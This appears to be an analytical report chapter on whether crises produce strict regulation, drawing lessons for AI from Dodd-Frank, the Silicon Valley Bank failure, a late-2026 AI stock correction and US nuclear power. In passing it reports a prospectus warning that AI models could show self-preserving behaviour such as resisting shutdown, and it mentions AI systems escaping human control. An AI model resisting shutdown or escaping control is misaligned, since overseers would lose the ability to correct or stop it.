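The AI winters and the technology layoffs cut companies' budgets but did not lead to new rules on AI. But after the financial crisis of 2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the largest overhaul of American financial regulation since the 1930s. The act is the clearest modern case of an economic collapse leading to strict regulation of the industry that caused it. Some of its rules still bind banks, but regulators never finished writing others, and Congress loosened several in 2018.

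### How mortgage losses became a general crisis

In the years before the crisis, American lenders made many home loans to people who could repay them only if house prices kept rising. CNN's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) describes how banks bundled poor loans into securities, rating agencies approved them, and investors around the world bought them. A lender that had sold a loan lost little if the borrower later stopped paying, so it had little reason to check whether the borrower could repay.

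Banks had also bought many of these securities themselves, mostly with borrowed money. A bank that borrowed $97 to buy $100 of assets would owe more than it owned if those assets lost 4 percent of their value. When house prices fell, lenders could not tell which banks were in this position, so they became reluctant to lend to any of them. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, and the government rescued the insurer AIG the next day. By October 2009 one in ten American workers was unemployed.

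Some bankers had seen trouble coming. In July 2007 Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, said that as long as the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance". In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), the Columbia law professor John Coffee argues that bankers carried on because a bank that stopped selling these securities would have fallen behind its rivals, and its senior staff would have lost bonuses worth millions of dollars. AI companies that expect severe dangers but fear losing the race are in a similar position.

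### Public money and the new law

In October 2008 Congress authorised up to $700 billion to rescue banks and other companies. Citigroup, one of the banks that took the money, lost $27.7 billion that year and still set aside $5.33 billion for bonuses.

Lindblom would expect officials to be lenient in a slump, because they badly need businesses to invest. But the banks had already cut their lending, so they had less left to threaten with, and some would have failed without government money. Regulators used their stronger position before Congress passed any new rules. In spring 2009 they tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. A bank that could not find private investors would have had to take the money from the Treasury.

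According to *After Dodd-Frank* (Ziegler and Woolley 2016), Barack Obama's team was under intense pressure even before he took office to follow the rescues with lasting rules. Democrats held large majorities in both chambers of Congress. The Senate passed the Dodd-Frank Act by 60 votes to 39, with three Republicans in favour, and Obama signed it on 21 July 2010.

### Did the Act make banks hold more capital?

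A bank's capital is, roughly, the money it has from shareholders and past profits, which it does not have to repay. The more capital it has, the larger the losses it can survive. Regulators compare capital with the bank's assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* give this ratio for large American banks since the crisis:

| Quarter | Capital ratio | Point in the story |
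|---|---|---|
| January to March 2009 | 5.2% | During the crisis |
| April to June 2010 | 8.8% | Last full quarter before the Act |
| October to December 2014 | 12.4% | Before the limit on banks' own trading took effect |
| October to December 2024 | 13.2% | Highest on record in this series |
| January to March 2026 | 12.4% | Latest figure |

The ratio more than doubled by the end of 2014, but half of that rise came before Obama signed the Act. The 2009 test explains part of the early rise. Banks that had just watched rivals collapse also had reasons to be careful, and some may have been preparing for the law. The figures are not perfectly comparable because the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) changed its definition of capital and some banks did not report every quarter.

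Much of the later rise probably came from international rules. In 2010 regulators from the main economies agreed on the Basel III capital standards, which American regulators adopted in 2013. According to the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), every large bank now needs a capital ratio of at least 4.5 percent plus a buffer of at least 2.5 percent, and the biggest banks need at least another 1 percent. European banks, which had to follow Basel III but mostly not Dodd-Frank, raised their capital too.

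The Act's clearest contribution to bank capital is the regular stress test. The Fed estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and uses the result to help set the bank's capital buffer. In June 2026 the Fed found that 32 banks could absorb nearly $708 billion of losses and keep lending (Federal Reserve, 2026). Their combined capital ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points, the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020 (American Banker, *Banks ace stress test but no capital changes at stake*). Without the Act, banks would probably still hold far more capital than in 2008, but regulators would know less about which of them could survive a shock.

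### Trading, mortgages and bonuses

The Act also included the Volcker Rule, named after the former Fed chairman Paul Volcker, which barred banks from trading securities for their own profit. It made exceptions for some trades, such as those that serve customers. The rule took effect only in July 2015, after heavy lobbying. Coffee concedes that this kind of trading did not cause the crisis, but thinks it sensible to limit the risks of a bank that the government cannot allow to fail. Regulators relaxed the rule in 2019. Among other changes, they stopped presuming that a bank had bought a security for its own profit if the bank held it for less than 60 days.

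The Dodd-Frank Act created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over consumer protection from several other agencies. The bureau dealt directly with the origin of the crisis by setting mortgage standards, including how much debt a borrower could have relative to income. But its work has depended heavily on who runs it. In February 2025 an acting director appointed by Donald Trump told its staff to stop nearly all work, and in July Congress cut its maximum funding by almost half.

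The Act did almost nothing to limit bankers' bonuses. Congress told regulators to discourage pay that rewarded dangerous risks. Under a 2011 draft rule, each large bank's board would have decided which employees, besides its top executives, could cause a serious loss and so fell under the strictest rules. This would have given banks a reason to name very few people, just as SB 53 gives AI companies a reason to promise little in their safety frameworks. A tougher 2016 draft would have made top executives at the largest banks wait four years for 60 percent of their bonuses. Regulators adopted neither draft. Coffee thinks the prospect of pay limits still pushed some traders to leave banks for hedge funds, so part of the risk moved to companies with fewer rules.

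The Act called for 400 rules and 87 studies, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary, according to Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. Delay helped the banks, because their lobbyists were still working on the details after most voters had stopped paying attention. Even so, Ziegler and Woolley find that a few small advocacy groups did better against the industry than theories like Culpepper's predict. Culpepper would expect the banks to win nearly everything at this stage.

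### The 2018 rollback

Dodd-Frank applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress, with votes from both parties, raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which rules to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed then wrote lighter rules for most banks in that range.

Coffee agrees that $50 billion was probably too low. But he points out that Countrywide, the largest lender of risky mortgages before the crisis, would have fallen between the old threshold and the new one. He wrote this in 2018, less than five years before a bank in the same range failed.

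### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank mostly served technology companies and the investors who funded them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $212 billion of assets when it failed. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal deposit insurance limit. The bank had put much of this money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

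On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after. Together, the two sums came to about 85 percent of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review. Customers of Washington Mutual withdrew about $19 billion over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

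The Fed blamed Silicon Valley Bank's failure first on the bank's managers and then on the Fed's own supervisors. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action but had not yet delivered it. They had the power to demand faster fixes but were slow to use it. The outside auditors that Illinois will require for AI companies will not have that power. They will be able to report a problem but not order a company to fix it.

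The Federal Reserve also estimated how Silicon Valley Bank would have fared under the older, stricter rules. The bank would have faced its first official stress test in 2020 instead of 2024. It would have had to count some losses on its securities, which would have cut its reported capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1 to 10.4 percent. It would also have needed about $14 billion more in cash and easily sold assets in February 2023.

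The older rules would not have stopped the run once it began. The extra $14 billion is only a tenth of the money that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw, and a ratio of 10.4 percent would still have been well above the minimum. The official stress tests of those years mostly assumed very low interest rates, so they might have missed the bank's main weakness. The older rules might have helped earlier, by making managers hold safer assets or raise capital in 2021, when investors were still confident. The Fed, quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), judged that tougher requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

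The Fed also blamed a change in attitude after 2018, as policy came to stress reducing the burden on banks and required supervisors to provide more proof before acting (DLA Piper, 2023). Michael Barr, who oversaw the Fed's review, was a Democratic appointee who wanted stricter rules, and the review faulted policies made under his Republican predecessor, Randal Quarles. The Fed's inspector general was more critical of the supervisors. According to Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), the inspector general did not blame the looser rules for weaker supervision, except while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets, and did not blame Quarles for making supervisors less assertive. Davis Polk is a law firm that advises banks, but the disagreement is a good reason to treat looser regulation as a contributing cause, not the main one.

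The bank's capital ratio of 12.1 percent matched the combined figure for the country's largest banks, so a regulator that relied on that number alone would have missed the danger. An AI company's results on a standard safety test could mislead outsiders in the same way.

Congress passed no major banking law after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, although the government had protected all the bank's depositors, including those whose deposits were not fully insured. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Seeks Stronger Bank Rules While Detailing Oversight Lapses* (2023) reported that Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, promised to revisit the rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements. After intense lobbying, Barr said in September 2024 that regulators would roughly halve the increase for the largest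 banks. They had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office.

### Coffee and Romano on laws made after a crash

Coffee (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that strict financial laws can pass only after a crash and that they then weaken. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, well-organised groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Each bank has much to gain from a weaker rule, while each member of the public loses only a little. A crash makes the public angry enough for an ambitious politician to organise it. Once the anger fades, the banks regain their advantage, and legislators and regulators gradually weaken the law.

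Coffee calls the prevention of financial crises a "political orphan". Investors' usual representatives may side with the banks, because stricter rules can mean fewer loans and jobs. It could be similarly hard to build support for preventing an AI catastrophe, since most people would enjoy the products now and nobody can identify the people a safety rule will save.

He notes that Europe moved more slowly than the United States after 2008 but reversed less of what it did. No party can take control of the whole European Union in one election, so lobbyists find it harder to undo a law there. They can still postpone one, as the delay to the EU's rules on high-risk AI shows.

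The Yale law professor Roberta Romano thinks laws made in a crisis are often bad. She argues that legislators have to act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they adopt existing proposals, often written for a different problem. The timing of Dodd-Frank supports this argument. Congress had set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find the causes of the crisis, but the commission reported in January 2011, six months after the Act became law.

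Yet experts might never have agreed on what caused the crisis, and voters may lose interest in a disaster before experts agree about it. The commission's majority thought the crisis was avoidable and blamed poor regulation, reckless borrowing and failures of management. Three Republican members disagreed and listed ten causes, according to Accounting Today's *Commission Reports on Financial Crisis Causes*, and a fourth mainly blamed government housing policy.

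Romano expects crisis laws to be too hard to remove, while Coffee expects them to be too easy to weaken. Dodd-Frank partly supports both views. Banks' capital has stayed above 11 percent since the spring of 2013, but the pay rule never took effect. Some rules last partly because large companies adapt to them. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, describing regulation as "a bit of a moat" that kept competitors out. The biggest AI companies might likewise defend an expensive audit rule because it kept competitors out.

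Romano proposes that crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress renews them, according to The Regulatory Review. This would help remove mistakes, and it is attractive for AI, where rules can become outdated quickly. But if Coffee is right, the laws would expire just when the public had stopped paying attention and the industry had recovered its strength.

Strict laws probably don't require a crash, though a crash may make them much more likely. Romano's own study covers 25 important American banking laws, 15 of which Congress passed outside a crisis or its aftermath. She finds that the ten crisis laws increased regulation more, though she accepts that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge, 2022) finds that crises explain the timing of securities laws much better than that of banking laws, and warns reformers against waiting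 for the next crisis.

### Why 2008 produced rules

Several circumstances favored reform after 2008. The harm was easy to see because millions of people had lost jobs or homes. Taxpayers had rescued the companies responsible, which angered voters and let officials impose conditions. The Fed and other regulators already had staff inside the big banks and legal powers over them. Reformers also had plans ready, including one for the consumer agency, which Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed in a 2007 article.

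The public also had someone to blame, though Coffee thinks this condition was weaker than it looked. People hated bailouts, but lenders, banks, rating agencies and regulators had all contributed to the crisis. He suggests that the laws passed after the crash of 1929 lasted longer partly because the villains were clearer and the reforms matched them better.

AI companies in December 2026 meet only some of these conditions. Trahan's bill gives Congress a plan, and OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack shows that investigators can sometimes trace harm to one company. But few voters have felt any harm from an AI system escaping control. No federal agency has powers over frontier models like the Fed's powers over banks, and a new agency would need years to hire people who understand the models. Taxpayers have not rescued an AI company, and a 2026 resolution opposes such a rescue. Refusing one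 would protect public money, but officials would lose the chance to demand safety conditions in return. Trump could also veto a strict AI law, whereas Obama wanted a strict law for finance.

The kind of disaster also matters. The 2008 crisis was financial, and Dodd-Frank dealt mostly with finance. If investors lost large sums on AI companies, Congress might limit how much those companies could borrow or make them disclose more about their accounts. It would have little reason to ask whether the companies' models could escape human control, unless someone had already written a provision on this into the bill.

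## The AI market fall of late 2026

Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell by more than 10 percent, led by AI companies and their suppliers. Investors call a drop of 10 percent from a recent high a correction and a drop of 20 percent a bear market. By 3 December the index had regained part of the loss and stood 8.2 percent above its level at the start of the year. The correction was less severe than the collapse after 2000, but it made it harder for some companies to raise the enormous sums they need for computing power.

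### From the September rate rise to the December revenue report

In September the Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in more than three years. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* explains that higher rates are a problem for AI companies because they still have to borrow billions of dollars for data centres. AI and chip shares also fell around the world that month, after Dario Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development. According to Investing News Network (2026), chip shares recovered within about a week, helped by the success of Meta's new AI assistant, Muse.

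The longer fall began in October. In the middle of the month, a chart of rising yields on CoreWeave's bonds spread online. CoreWeave rents out AI chips and has borrowed heavily to buy them, and a rising yield means lenders want a higher return for the risk. AI shares fell worldwide. On 29 October Alphabet, Google's parent company, had its worst stock market loss ever, according to AP's *Stocks surge, and the Dow soars 1,500 points as oil prices tumble*. By 2 November, the day before the election, the Nasdaq-100 index of large, mostly technology companies was in a correction.

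The market rose on 4 November, once it was clear that Democrats had won Congress, and fell hard the next day. The S&P 500 lost 4.4 percent, its worst day since April 2025. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* reports that the chip company Nvidia fell 9.3 percent and its rival AMD 17.3 percent. Reports differ because some give the 5.5 percent fall in the broad Nasdaq Composite and others the 6.4 percent fall in the Nasdaq-100. The Nasdaq-100's fall erased about $2.3 trillion of value, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

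On 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of an affair with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of spying for China. On 19 November, Anthropic became the first specialist frontier AI company to go public. Its shares rose that day, but the S&P 500 fell 2 percent.

On 20 November the index fell another 3.7 percent. Nvidia lost 14 percent after Reuters reported that US regulators were investigating its accounting, according to NDTV Profit. The Nasdaq Composite fell 10 percent that week, its worst since March 2020. Nvidia then reinstated Huang, and the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025.

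On the evening of 3 December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was missing its revenue target for the quarter. The next day South Korea's main index fell 5.2 percent and Japan's fell 2.7 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. SoftBank, a Japanese company that has invested heavily in OpenAI, fell by as much as 10 percent.

### How a share fall reaches an AI company

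A company neither gains nor loses cash when investors trade its existing shares, but a lower share price hurts it when it next needs money.

OpenAI is not listed on a stock exchange, but it sells new shares to selected investors. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI no cumple su meta de ingresos del cuarto trimestre* (2026). The lower valuation alone would have made little difference, because raising the full $30 billion would have meant selling 2.3 percent of the company instead of 2.1 percent. Raising a third less money matters more. But the new valuation is about 47 percent higher than the previous one of $852 billion, so investors had hardly abandoned the company.

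Debt matters more for the companies that build data centres. In November CoreWeave said it would not sell ordinary bonds at current prices and would instead borrow against its customer contracts. Its banks then began selling a loan backed by its contract with Meta. Lenders can accept that contract as backing because Meta makes large profits. They would probably ask for better terms, or refuse to lend, if the customer were an unprofitable AI company.

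An AI company can also depend on an investor's debt. In September SoftBank sold $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds, which riskier borrowers issue, to help pay for its investment in OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) describes it as the largest corporate bond sale of its kind anywhere. If lenders lose confidence in SoftBank, OpenAI could lose one of its main backers.

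Many of the industry's suppliers are also its investors. Amazon owns nearly 15 percent of Anthropic and Google about 13 percent, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, and both sell it computing power. Nvidia invests in AI companies and lends to them, and they buy its chips. Critics call this circular financing. Suppose Nvidia puts $10 billion into a company that spends all of it on Nvidia chips. Nvidia's sales rise by $10 billion, which makes its shares more attractive. If Nvidia then becomes too cautious to invest, the customer buys fewer chips, Nvidia's sales fall, and investors have another reason to sell.

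The largest obligations are contracts for computing power. AI companies reserve it years ahead, and the payments do not shrink automatically when revenue is lower than expected. Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion by 2045. About half of that is due by 2030, and about $70 billion in the next 12 months, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17*. These contracts also put suppliers at risk. OpenAI accounts for about half of the computing orders that Oracle has yet to deliver, so Oracle might rather renegotiate than let OpenAI fail.

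### OpenAI's revenue and its commitments

News reports gave different figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue, a projection that often multiplies one month's revenue by 12. In late September a source told Reuters that the figure was approaching $70 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. About ten days later, Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors the September figure was almost $50 billion.

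The lower figure is much better supported. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said publicly in November that the company had ended the third quarter at close to $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the higher number came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which counts sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI does not. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gives a different explanation, that investors added OpenAI's reported growth of 70 percent to their own guess of $40 billion.

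OpenAI's actual revenue for the quarter, about $10 billion, also fits the lower figure of $50 billion. If annualised revenue grew by 70 percent to $50 billion, it began the quarter at about $29 billion and averaged about $40 billion, which gives $10 billion for three months. With the same growth to $70 billion, revenue for the quarter should have been nearly $14 billion.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries the *Wall Street Journal* report of 3 December, says OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal forecast for the quarter, which implies a forecast of around $62 billion. The report attributes much of the shortfall to the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. It also says OpenAI has agreed to buy about $750 billion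 of computing power by the end of the decade.

If OpenAI put the $130 billion it reported on its balance sheet and the $20 billion it is now raising toward those commitments, it would still need $600 billion from revenue or investors. The table shows how much it would have to raise if it also spent all its revenue over the next four years on the commitments, with revenue starting at $50 billion a year and growing at different rates. It also shows how much of the company the new investors would then own.

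| Yearly growth | Revenue over four years | Still to raise | New investors' share at a $1.25 trillion valuation | New investors' share if the valuation halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 billion | $400 billion | 24% | 39% |
| 30% | About $400 billion | About $200 billion | 14% | 24% |
| 50% | About $610 billion | Nothing | None | None |

OpenAI's real position is worse than this, because it also has to pay staff and other costs, and some of the $130 billion may not be cash. But 50 percent annual growth would be slow by its recent standards. Its annualised revenue rose from $20 billion to $50 billion between January and September, then stopped growing.

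A low share price does the most harm to a company whose revenue is disappointing. OpenAI could ignore the stock market if its revenue grew by 50 percent. If growth were 30 percent and its valuation halved, it would have to sell about a quarter of the company, instead of a seventh, to raise the money it needed. Its existing owners might then prefer to cut spending or release products faster to bring in revenue sooner.

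### Why AI shares fell

Higher interest rates help explain the fall in October. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5.3 percent that month, which made borrowing more expensive and made profits in the distant future less valuable to investors today. Rates explain the worst days, 5 and 20 November, less well. Yields fell on both days, partly because frightened investors were buying government bonds.

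Doubts about whether AI spending will pay off lasted through the whole period. Microsoft rose 6.7 percent and Amazon 6.1 percent the day after the election, partly because investors expected them to spend less if data-centre construction slowed, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. This suggests investors were not confident that every new data centre would make money. The fall a month later, after the report on OpenAI's revenue, had nothing to do with a new law or a change in interest rates.

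Trouble at Nvidia explains part of the market's fall in the week that ended on 20 November. The company reported strong results that week, so the damage came mainly from Huang's departure and the reported accounting investigation. Nvidia is so large that a given percentage change in its share price moves the S&P 500 more than the same change at nearly any other company. Its shares jumped on the day Huang returned, which suggests that his absence had mattered.

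Fear of regulation hurt some companies. Voters in Texas and Georgia, two of the main data-centre states, had just elected Democrats who were critical of the industry when, on 4 November, shares in the data-centre operator Hut 8 fell 23 percent and those of its competitor IREN fell 11 percent. The S&P 500 rose 1.6 percent that day, so general worry about the economy cannot explain these falls.

The much larger fall on 5 November is harder to attribute to the election. Investors already knew who had won, and the market as a whole had risen on the news a day earlier. They may have needed time to consider what a Democratic Congress would do, and Chuck Schumer set out some of his plans on the 5th. But Claims Journal also mentions fears that AI spending would not bring sufficient returns, and AP also cites the cost of borrowing.

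If the election had permanently lowered the value of the whole market, share prices should have stayed down. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026) and its pages for 13 November and 3 December give AP's closing figures. The changes below are from the close on election day, 3 November.

| Close on | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
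| 4 November | +1.6% | +1.4% | Democrats had won Congress |
| 5 November | −2.8% | −4.2% | AI shares had their worst day since the vote |
| 13 November | −0.1% | −0.9% | The market had its first winning week since early October |
| 20 November | −8.7% | −10.9% | Nvidia had lost 14% in a day |
| 3 December | −2.2% | −2.4% | The report on OpenAI's revenue appeared that evening |

Ten days after the election, the S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had been when people voted. But the index includes many companies that have little to do with AI, and good news for those companies could have hidden a lasting fall in AI shares.

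Anthropic's expected value is a more direct measure. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion. Later that month, after seeing its finances, they lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion. After 5 November they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion. Nearly three-quarters of the decline came before the election.

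The election probably did lasting damage to some data-centre builders and contributed to one very bad day for the market. The correction would very likely have happened without the election, since the Nasdaq-100 was already in correction when the polls opened.

Lindblom's theory predicts that officials will drop a reform when investors react badly to it. There was little sign of that by early December. Lori Trahan described a stronger version of her AI bill on 1 December, after the worst of the fall. But proposing a bill is much less risky for a politician than passing one, and the market had partly recovered by then. A long fall in which voters lost their jobs or pensions would be a more serious test of the theory.

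### Anthropic raises money in a falling market

Anthropic's stock market listing suggests that the correction did not seriously limit what frontier AI companies could do. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had ever raised by listing on a stock market. The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut* reports that about $79.4 billion of this went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD and others bought another $26 billion of shares directly.

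Anthropic therefore received about $105 billion, enough to pay for its computing commitments for about a year and a half without using any revenue. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives its annualised revenue as $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and its growth was slowing. Its shares fell back almost to $83 on their second day but were 45 percent above that price by 3 December.

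Investors sold AI shares in September when Amodei called for slower development, but his position did not stop Anthropic, the company he runs, from raising money. Two months later, investors bought a record amount of its shares. They may not have believed that Anthropic would slow down much, or may have expected its competitors to slow down too.

The listing also puts new pressure on Anthropic, which must now publish its results every quarter and whose shareholders can sell at once if growth disappoints them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, the seven co-founders have pledged to give 80 percent of their shares to charity, and safety campaigners published an open letter accusing the company of a reckless pursuit of power. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters. Amodei said at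 the stock exchange that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". The money makes it easier to fund safety research or delay a release, but Anthropic has promised most of it to its computing suppliers.

A listed company also has to warn investors about serious risks. Anthropic's prospectus said its models could show "self-preserving behaviors", such as attempts to resist being shut down. Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so these warnings have more legal force than most voluntary safety promises. But they mainly protect the company, because shareholders who have read the warning will find it harder to sue if the danger turns out to be real. Disclosure law does not require Anthropic to reduce the danger.

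### Did the companies behave differently?

The clearest changes were in how companies raise and earn money. CoreWeave changed how it borrows, and OpenAI reduced the amount it wanted to raise. OpenAI had also cut the prices of its cheaper models and was preparing to show ads to more ChatGPT users, but it had started both before the December report.

No public evidence shows that a frontier AI company cancelled a data centre because of the fall in share prices. Banks did pause a large loan for Nvidia chips at a data centre in Malaysia, but this came days after the United States began to require licences for exporting such chips there. Local opponents had stopped many American projects for reasons unrelated to share prices.

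There is also no good evidence that companies cut their capital spending plans. Anthropic's commitments may even have grown. Reuters reported in September that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over ten years, and the figure reported in November was $900 billion, though part of the difference may come from counting a longer period. Lu Zhang, who runs the investment firm Fusion Fund, said in September that large technology companies have to keep investing "regardless (of whether) they like it or not", because they cannot let a competitor control the supply of computing power. She said this before the correction, but the competition she described had not ended.

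There is also no public evidence that the fall led to layoffs at frontier AI companies or to cuts in their safety staff. This is only weakly reassuring, because two months is a short time for a budget to change and companies do not usually publish what they spend on safety.

Several delays happened around the same time as the market fall, but none was clearly caused by it. In September, before share prices peaked, OpenAI withdrew its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards. Sam Altman had also ruled out listing the company in 2026, citing safety. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model until January coincided with the largest fundraising of its kind, so a shortage of money is an unlikely cause.

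In early December Anthropic also postponed the release of a new model, according to Sky News Arabia. The report gives no reason for the delay, but mentions it alongside new warnings that AI could break the encryption that protects data online. Security concerns may have led to the delay, but this is a guess.

A hurried release would be the more worrying result of financial pressure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI, while trying to revive its sales, was preparing to launch models for new markets such as cybersecurity. Hacking is one of the dangerous capabilities its safety framework covers, so OpenAI would be seeking revenue in an area that needs particular care. There is no evidence that it has weakened its tests or moved up a launch. A release before outside evaluators had finished their work would be a better sign of trouble, especially if OpenAI had given them more time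 with earlier models.

The correction scores poorly on the five questions. Any demands from investors who sold AI shares were for lower spending and faster profits. Companies changed some of their financing in response, but made no known changes concerning loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Share prices had begun to recover within weeks.

### Should the government rescue an AI company?

On 29 October, before the worst of the fall, progressive Democrats in the House introduced a resolution saying the government should not bail out AI companies if the bubble burst. HR NEWS (2026) describes it as a warning, because nobody had proposed a bailout. Passing the resolution would not prevent a later Congress from voting for one.

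In early December there was no emergency to justify a rescue. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since 1969, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Close Narrowly Mixed Following Choppy Trading Day*.

The usual argument for a bailout is that a failure would spread. If OpenAI could not pay for its computing, Oracle would lose much of its expected business, lenders to data-centre builders might not get their money back, and SoftBank would face losses on an investment it made partly with borrowed money. Pension funds hold shares in many of these companies. AI investment also helped the US economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the most recent quarter, so a sudden stop in that investment would affect even people who don't use AI.

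An AI company's bankruptcy could also pose a danger that a bank's failure does not. A court would have to find money for the company's creditors, and the weights of its models would be among its most valuable assets. The highest bidder might have poor security or no interest in safety, and staff who knew how to monitor the models might already have left. The government could rescue the company to keep those staff in place, and could attach conditions to its money, as it did with the banks in 2009.

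The main argument against a bailout is that expecting one makes companies less careful. Investors would lend to an AI company at lower interest rates if they thought taxpayers would cover its losses, and the company could then sign even larger contracts. If those contracts lost money, taxpayers would bear part of the loss.

A government rescue might also fund the race it was meant to make safer. If the government took shares in exchange for its money, it would earn more when the company released products quickly, and regulators might hesitate to delay them. An AI company is also easier to replace than a large bank. Customers of a failed bank can lose access to their savings overnight. If an AI company failed, most of its customers could switch to a competitor, though some would find this expensive.

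Congress has options between saving a failing AI company and letting creditors sell everything it owns. It could protect banks and pension funds from the worst losses while the company's shareholders lost their money. It could also require frontier AI companies to plan for their own orderly failure, as the Dodd-Frank Act requires of large banks. Such a plan could name a secure custodian for the model weights and set aside money to keep safety staff working until a court approved a buyer.

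## Nuclear power: referendums, accidents and costs

The nuclear industry has faced sceptical investors, hostile voters and new regulations for about fifty years, far longer than AI companies have. American utilities ordered 259 reactors between 1953 and 1978 and later cancelled 124 of them, and several European countries voted on whether to have nuclear power. Over the same decades American reactors became much more reliable and probably much safer, though the votes contributed little to these improvements.

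### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

US utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors four years before a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted on 28 March 1979. Many people nevertheless believe the accident ended reactor construction in the United States. The figures below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a US government collection of energy statistics.

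| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1971 | 138 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1984 | 0 | 60 | 87 |
| 1985–2003 | 0 | 11 | 104 |

Reactor orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, and 43 percent of all cancellations came before 1979. In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of their nuclear projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

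The utilities had expected to sell far more electricity than they did. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) shows that until 1972 they forecast growth in peak demand of about 7 percent a year or more, enough to double it in ten years. The 1973 oil embargo then raised electricity prices and slowed the economy. By the early 1980s the forecasts had fallen to about 2 to 4 percent. At 3 percent a year, demand takes 23 years to double, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered.

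By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, and they gave slower demand as a reason for about half of them. They cited trouble raising money for 44 and changing regulation for just under 40, often alongside other reasons. State regulators generally let a utility charge its customers for an abandoned reactor only if the spending had been prudent, so utilities had a motive to blame events outside their control. But demand had in fact slowed, and utilities also cancelled 39 planned fossil-fuel plants, which can't be explained by opposition to nuclear power.

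Cost and politics are hard to separate completely. When opponents delayed a reactor, its owner paid interest for longer on money already borrowed. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) measures one source of delay, the involvement of state governments in federal licensing. Reactors in states that were one standard deviation more involved waited 9 percent longer for an operating licence. A delay of that size would have been expensive, but it could hardly have made orders collapse within a year.

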